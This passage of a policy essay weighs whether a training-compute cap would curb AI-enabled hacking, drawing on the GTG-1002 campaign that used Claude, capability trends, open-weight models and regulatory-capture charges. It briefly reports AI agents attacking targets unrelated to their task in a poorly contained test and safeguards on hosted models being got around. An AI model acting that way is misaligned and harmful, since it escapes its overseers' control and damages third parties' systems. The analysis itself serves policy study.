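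The first premise has fairly good support. Verizon found that attackers exploit known flaws within days, while organisations take about a month to repair them. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that AI now finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. But they point out that the campaigns known by mid-2026 relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. Defences against these weaknesses are decades old. A delay would help only if organisations used it to do security work they had already been putting off.

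Amodei thinks proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He would now spend it on understanding and aligning current models. That might prevent another accident like OpenAI's, but it would do less against a spy who gives an obedient model a cover story. For hacking, the most useful work would probably be repairing the flaws that AI finds. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a preview of Anthropic's most advanced model found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Once users install the fixes, no attacker can exploit those flaws, whatever model the attacker has, so extra time would help if somebody made the repairs.

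The timing counts against the third premise. Amodei's forecast runs to September 2027, and MIRI allowed one to two years for its agreement to take effect. A treaty that governments began negotiating now would probably come too late for the danger he describes.

### Withholding the next level

A second reconstruction of the argument for a cap is based on how quickly hacking ability has risen as models improved, and on the expectation that the next level will be more dangerous. A cap would not take away the abilities attackers already have, but it could keep developers from reaching that next level for years, which would make it worthwhile.

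The rise is well documented. Besides AISI's results, Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack on a company as the best model eighteen months earlier. A full attempt cost about £65.

It is less clear that more training compute caused the rise. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that cybersecurity ability improved as pretraining loss fell, but also that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss and scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that when the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute and predicted ability reasonably well. It adds that developers now get much of their improvement from distillation,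 synthetic data and post-training, which rules written for pretraining often miss.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including ones that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases far less. His statement is reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed most of these models. The figure is also a reason to suspect that outside estimates for earlier models, such as the speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Opus 4, are too high.

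A cap of 10^24 does better. Suppose the next level of hacking ability needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, that level will fit under the cap after

log(100) ÷ log(3) ≈ 4.2 years

and if it improves tenfold, after 2 years. If the next level needs only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the delay is between 1.5 and 3.1 years. Any of these is longer than the 4 to 7 months by which open-weight models currently trail closed ones at hacking. The trend argument therefore gives real support to a low cap and little to a high one, provided that nobody cheats and that better post-training doesn't reach the same ability first.

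The cap's "next level" would begin above what the public has seen, because the draft agreement exempts any model created before it takes effect, whether or not a company has released it. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last clearly more capable than its best public model. Developers who saw a treaty coming would also have a strong reason to finish large training runs before the deadline.

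The delay also depends on the owners of the exempt models keeping them secure. Anthropic evidently considers theft a serious risk. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve model weight security and alignment. If somebody stole and published a leading model's weights, attackers would immediately gain the next level of capability, and limiting training could not reverse that.

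### An ability already in circulation

A cap on future models alone can't prevent attacks like those of 2025 and 2026, because attackers used existing models, and governments can't recall the ones that anyone can download. To prevent such attacks, governments would have had to cap capability earlier, below the level of those models, or would now have to suppress copies on private computers all over the world.

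This follows from the compute figures and the draft's exemption, though nobody has put it in quite this form. Woodward and Rogoyski offer a precedent. During the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. People published the methods and shared the software anyway, industry objected, and the government had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in open-weight models, because they too are software that anyone can copy at almost no cost.

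The encryption precedent is strong evidence against recalling models, but weaker evidence against limiting new training. A capable programmer in the 1990s could write a new encryption program on a home computer, whereas training a new frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that come from very few factories. The argument therefore refutes the case for a cap meant to undo the 2025 campaigns, but does not weaken the trend argument.

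### What the framework and the operators contributed

Critics of the 2025 report could object that a cap would limit the wrong component. GTG-1002's tools were ordinary, its techniques were old, and its people built the framework and chose the targets. If they did the damage and Claude was only one replaceable part, limiting model training won't prevent much of it.

Anthropic provided a premise for this argument when it concluded in its own report that hacking capability increasingly comes from "orchestration of commodity resources rather than technical innovation". But in the next sentence it warned that such attacks could spread as AI became "more capable of autonomous operation", so it didn't mean that the model's quality was irrelevant. Neither Anthropic nor the critics applied the point about orchestration to a cap.

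One would test the objection by changing only the model. AISI nearly did this on its hardest network, where two new models always succeeded and an older one always failed. In real attacks with ARTEX, however, cheap DeepSeek models were good enough. The objection is therefore right about poorly defended targets, which are numerous, and probably wrong about well-defended ones. It also doesn't hold for models that are weak enough. An early-2023 model, which could manage only tasks that take an expert under ten minutes, would probably have been useless in GTG-1002's framework.

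Frameworks would also be no easier for governments to control than models. A framework is a modest amount of ordinary software, and copies of ARTEX stayed online after its developer withdrew it.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how people deploy and contain capable models. In the Hugging Face accident, they blame OpenAI for switching off safeguards and isolating the test badly, and they think the models were following instructions to find complex routes through a computer system. Amodei describes the same agents as attacking targets unrelated to their task. On either account, better containment would have prevented the accident, and a company can improve its containment without any limit on training. GTG-1002's operators, however, wanted their agents inside other people's networks, so containment that depends on the user would not have stopped them.

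### Defenders and the same abilities

In its report, Anthropic asked why it should "continue to develop and release" AI models if attackers can misuse them on this scale. It answered that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it "crucial for cyber defense". This argument holds only if attackers will get such abilities whether or not Anthropic builds them, in which case a company that stops building them helps only the attackers. Anthropic states that premise only in passing, when it calls sophisticated attacks inevitable.

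OpenAI's leaders reason similarly in *People must remain in control of the future*. They call for limits on superintelligence, but they also list defence against cyber threats among the benefits of AI and call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

There is decent evidence that AI helps defenders. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the GTG-1002 case. Woodward and Rogoyski describe Google's Big Sleep agent, which in July 2025 identified a critical flaw in the SQLite database software that only attackers had known about, in time for developers to fix it. They also cite IBM's finding that organisations that use AI and automation heavily in security save over two million dollars per breach on average. That figure may overstate AI's benefit, since organisations that can afford such tools probably have better security in other ways too.

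Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, examined whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and concluded that no single answer covers the whole field. Lohn collected nine established arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender, then considered how AI might change each. For example, defenders design their own networks and can watch what happens in them, while an attacker needs only one success and can tolerate mistakes that a defender can't. Woodward and Rogoyski think the answer differs by organisation. A rich company can use AI in its defences, but an underfunded one with old systems faces better-equipped attackers and can't adopt the new tools.

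The defence argument is a weaker objection to a cap than it first seems, because the exemption for existing models would let security teams keep using Claude or GPT-6.2 Astra. They would lose only later models, which attackers would lose too. To sustain the objection, Anthropic would have to show that the next generation will help defenders more than attackers, which nobody has shown so far.

The argument is much stronger against withdrawing models already in use. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because somebody had found a way around their safeguards and exposed their hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July,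 with tighter safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and government users in allied countries had lost access without warning. Those users would have had to defend themselves with something else in the meantime, while attackers with downloaded models could keep using them.

### Why the drafters don't need the hacking evidence

When MIRI explained its thresholds in November 2025, it wrote that frontier models "aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense", referring to superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it. MIRI lists helping novices make biological or chemical weapons and speeding up AI research, but not hacking, as signs that current models might be getting close to some dangerous abilities.

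Its case for a cap has three premises:

1. If anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, the result will most likely be a catastrophe.
2. Nobody knows how much training compute that would take.
3. A limit that is too low costs the world a lot of useful AI, but one that is too high could be fatal.

MIRI concludes that the limit should be well below today's frontier, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance. None of the argument's premises concern hackers, so it would be no weaker if Anthropic had exaggerated the whole GTG-1002 campaign. A critic would have to dispute the forecast of catastrophe, or argue that the lost benefits are too large to give up on the basis of a guess.

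The exemption for existing models makes the cap useless as a response to the campaigns, but it is consistent with the rest of the draft because the drafters thought the world could tolerate the models it already had.

MIRI discusses people with a different aim, who want a limit low enough that nobody ever trains a model more capable than existing ones. Its example is somebody worried about job losses, for whom even small improvements matter. Much the same is true of somebody worried about hacking. MIRI and these people could all accept a limit of 10^24 FLOP today, but they would disagree later, as better methods let developers train more capable models under the same limit. MIRI could tolerate models somewhat better than today's if they were still safely short of superintelligence, while somebody worried about hacking would want the limit lowered with every gain in efficiency.

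Events in 2026 somewhat weaken the "not yet dangerous" judgement. The spying and theft weaken it least, because they are far less serious than the human extinction MIRI fears. The Hugging Face accident is closer to that fear, because the models reached a company that OpenAI hadn't meant them to, although the damage was slight. The most serious case is AI's growing role in AI research. In 2025 MIRI thought it plausible that AI could do frontier research by itself within a couple of years. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. These events don't establish that an existing model could cause a catastrophe, but MIRI was relying on a margin between the current frontier and dangerous AI, and that margin has shrunk by an unknown amount.

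The case for leaving old models in use depends on their being tolerable. If that judgement proved wrong, lowering the training thresholds wouldn't be enough. The draft lets its technical body test new models and revise the thresholds, but these wouldn't restrict the use of models already trained. Evidence that the 2026 models are dangerous would therefore strengthen the case for controlling AI in general but weaken the case for a cap that exempts them.

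Hacking has a political role in MIRI's plans. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says that an alarming crisis or near miss might move governments to act quickly. It suggests that the United States and China first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. Work on something similar to those channels has begun, since Amodei welcomes White House steps to establish an incident hotline with China in his November essay. The promise would be hard to verify. GTG-1002's spying on companies and agencies might not have broken it, and China denied the accusation, which rested largely on evidence that Anthropic kept private. Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can prove who ran an attack. The draft agreement would also let states, as a last resort, carry out targeted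 cyber operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

### The charge of self-interest

After Anthropic published its report, Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, called for AI regulation. Yann LeCun replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reported, and that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Debrief's *Anthropic’s First Autonomous AI Hack Claim Exposes the New Front* observed more mildly that the report presents Anthropic as a "responsible" producer in future debates about regulation, which might extend to open models.

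LeCun had an interest of his own, since he then worked at Meta, which had pioneered open-weight releases. His accusation can be at least partly tested, because Anthropic has published what it wants from governments.

| When | What Anthropic or its chief executive asked for |
|---|---|
| Paris AI summit, early 2025 | Government enforcement of transparency about safety plans; help with measuring cyber and other security risks |
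| Report on GTG-1002, November 2025 | Investment in safeguards, better detection, sharing of threat information within the industry |
| June 2026 | Government power to block dangerous AI; testing before release; export controls on chips |
| November 2026 | Laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing; embedded outside evaluators; speed limits on AI that improves itself; a slower pace at the frontier |

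The report does not propose a law, a cap or a restriction on open models. Anthropic already wanted enforced transparency before the campaign, and Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, confirms that transparency laws and chip export controls were among the company's main requests until that summer. He then went further, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). None of these documents proposes a ban on open-weight models, so LeCun's claim about Anthropic's purpose lacks direct support.

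His worry about the effect is more reasonable. If a test or a regulator finds a problem, a developer can add safeguards to a model it hosts but not to one whose weights it has published, so a duty to keep dangerous abilities away from users would fall hardest on open releases. Export controls also slow the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models, and Anthropic openly defends the controls as a way to keep democracies ahead in computing power. Anthropic also stood to benefit commercially. The Decoder noted that when Amodei made his new proposals in June 2026, the company had just filed a draft for a stock market listing and released Claude Fable 5.

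A cap that exempted existing models would be very useful for regulatory capture. Companies that already had models above 10^24 FLOP could keep selling them, and no newcomer could legally train a competitor. If Anthropic had published the GTG-1002 report to gain that advantage, it would probably have asked for a halt, but its chief executive argues against one. His opposition could also be self-interested, since a halt would end the company's main business of building better models. Motives don't settle the matter either way, so the campaign's details need checking regardless of who gains from them.

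### Hosted and downloadable models

Anthropic caught GTG-1002 because the attackers' requests ran on its own service. If the group had used a downloaded model, no developer would have seen the requests. One could also argue, then, against controls that push attackers from hosted models to downloadable ones, because such controls would make the next campaign harder to detect.

The premise about detection is true but can be overstated. Anthropic needed up to two weeks to detect the attackers, who had already broken into several organisations by then. Evidence from victims, malware and servers left open has also led investigators to attacks that used downloadable models, though these discoveries took more luck and usually came later.

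A cap on all training would have drawbacks as well as benefits, but it would help detection in one respect. Without a cap, a downloadable model will probably match today's best hosted models at hacking within about half a year of their release, if the recent lag continues. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, nobody could legally train such a downloadable model for some time. The best hosted models would keep their lead, and attackers who needed the highest quality would have to use a hosted service, where somebody might notice them.

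On the other hand, a cap would push developers to improve small models. A model trained within the limit will usually be small enough to run privately on a few chips. Attackers who are satisfied with existing open-weight models, as most ARTEX users apparently are, would have no reason to return to a monitored service.

Controls on access to hosted models more clearly undermine detection. The United States has tried them twice. In January 2025 it placed the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control, but it rescinded the rule that May, before the main obligations took effect. The June 2026 order then cut off foreign users of two hosted models. Both measures covered only models whose developers can watch for misuse, not models that anyone can download. After the second, the French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models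 that might be switched off overnight, and Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries keep open-weight models as a hedge. Legitimate users who switch to open-weight models help pay for and improve models that nobody monitors.

### Limits on capability instead of compute

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would rise as safeguards improved. A limit on capability could in principle target hacking directly, but one based on perplexity, the measure they favour, would not. Pachocki wants to use perplexity "and other measurements". In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be. A government that wanted to limit hacking ability couldn't tell from a model's perplexity whether the model had exceeded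 that limit.

A limit on pretraining loss would be especially poor at restraining hacking ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning. That later stage of training suits hacking well, since a computer can check automatically whether a break-in worked. Kaplan warned, in Lorica's summary, that such a limit would give developers an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning. A model could therefore stay at the agreed loss while becoming much better at breaking into networks. According to Davidmanheim, a common limit would also restrict Anthropic and OpenAI differently unless they corrected for how their models split text. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token.

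Developers would wait to raise the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a stated milestone. This condition is also aimed at something other than hackers. Kaplan likewise wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. Better monitoring might reveal a model that deceives its developer, and on a hosted service it might also expose a customer like GTG-1002, but it wouldn't help against attackers who run a model themselves. To slow those attackers, the limits would have to bind companies that publish their models' weights, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and the "other measurements" would have to include hacking tests on the finished model before release.
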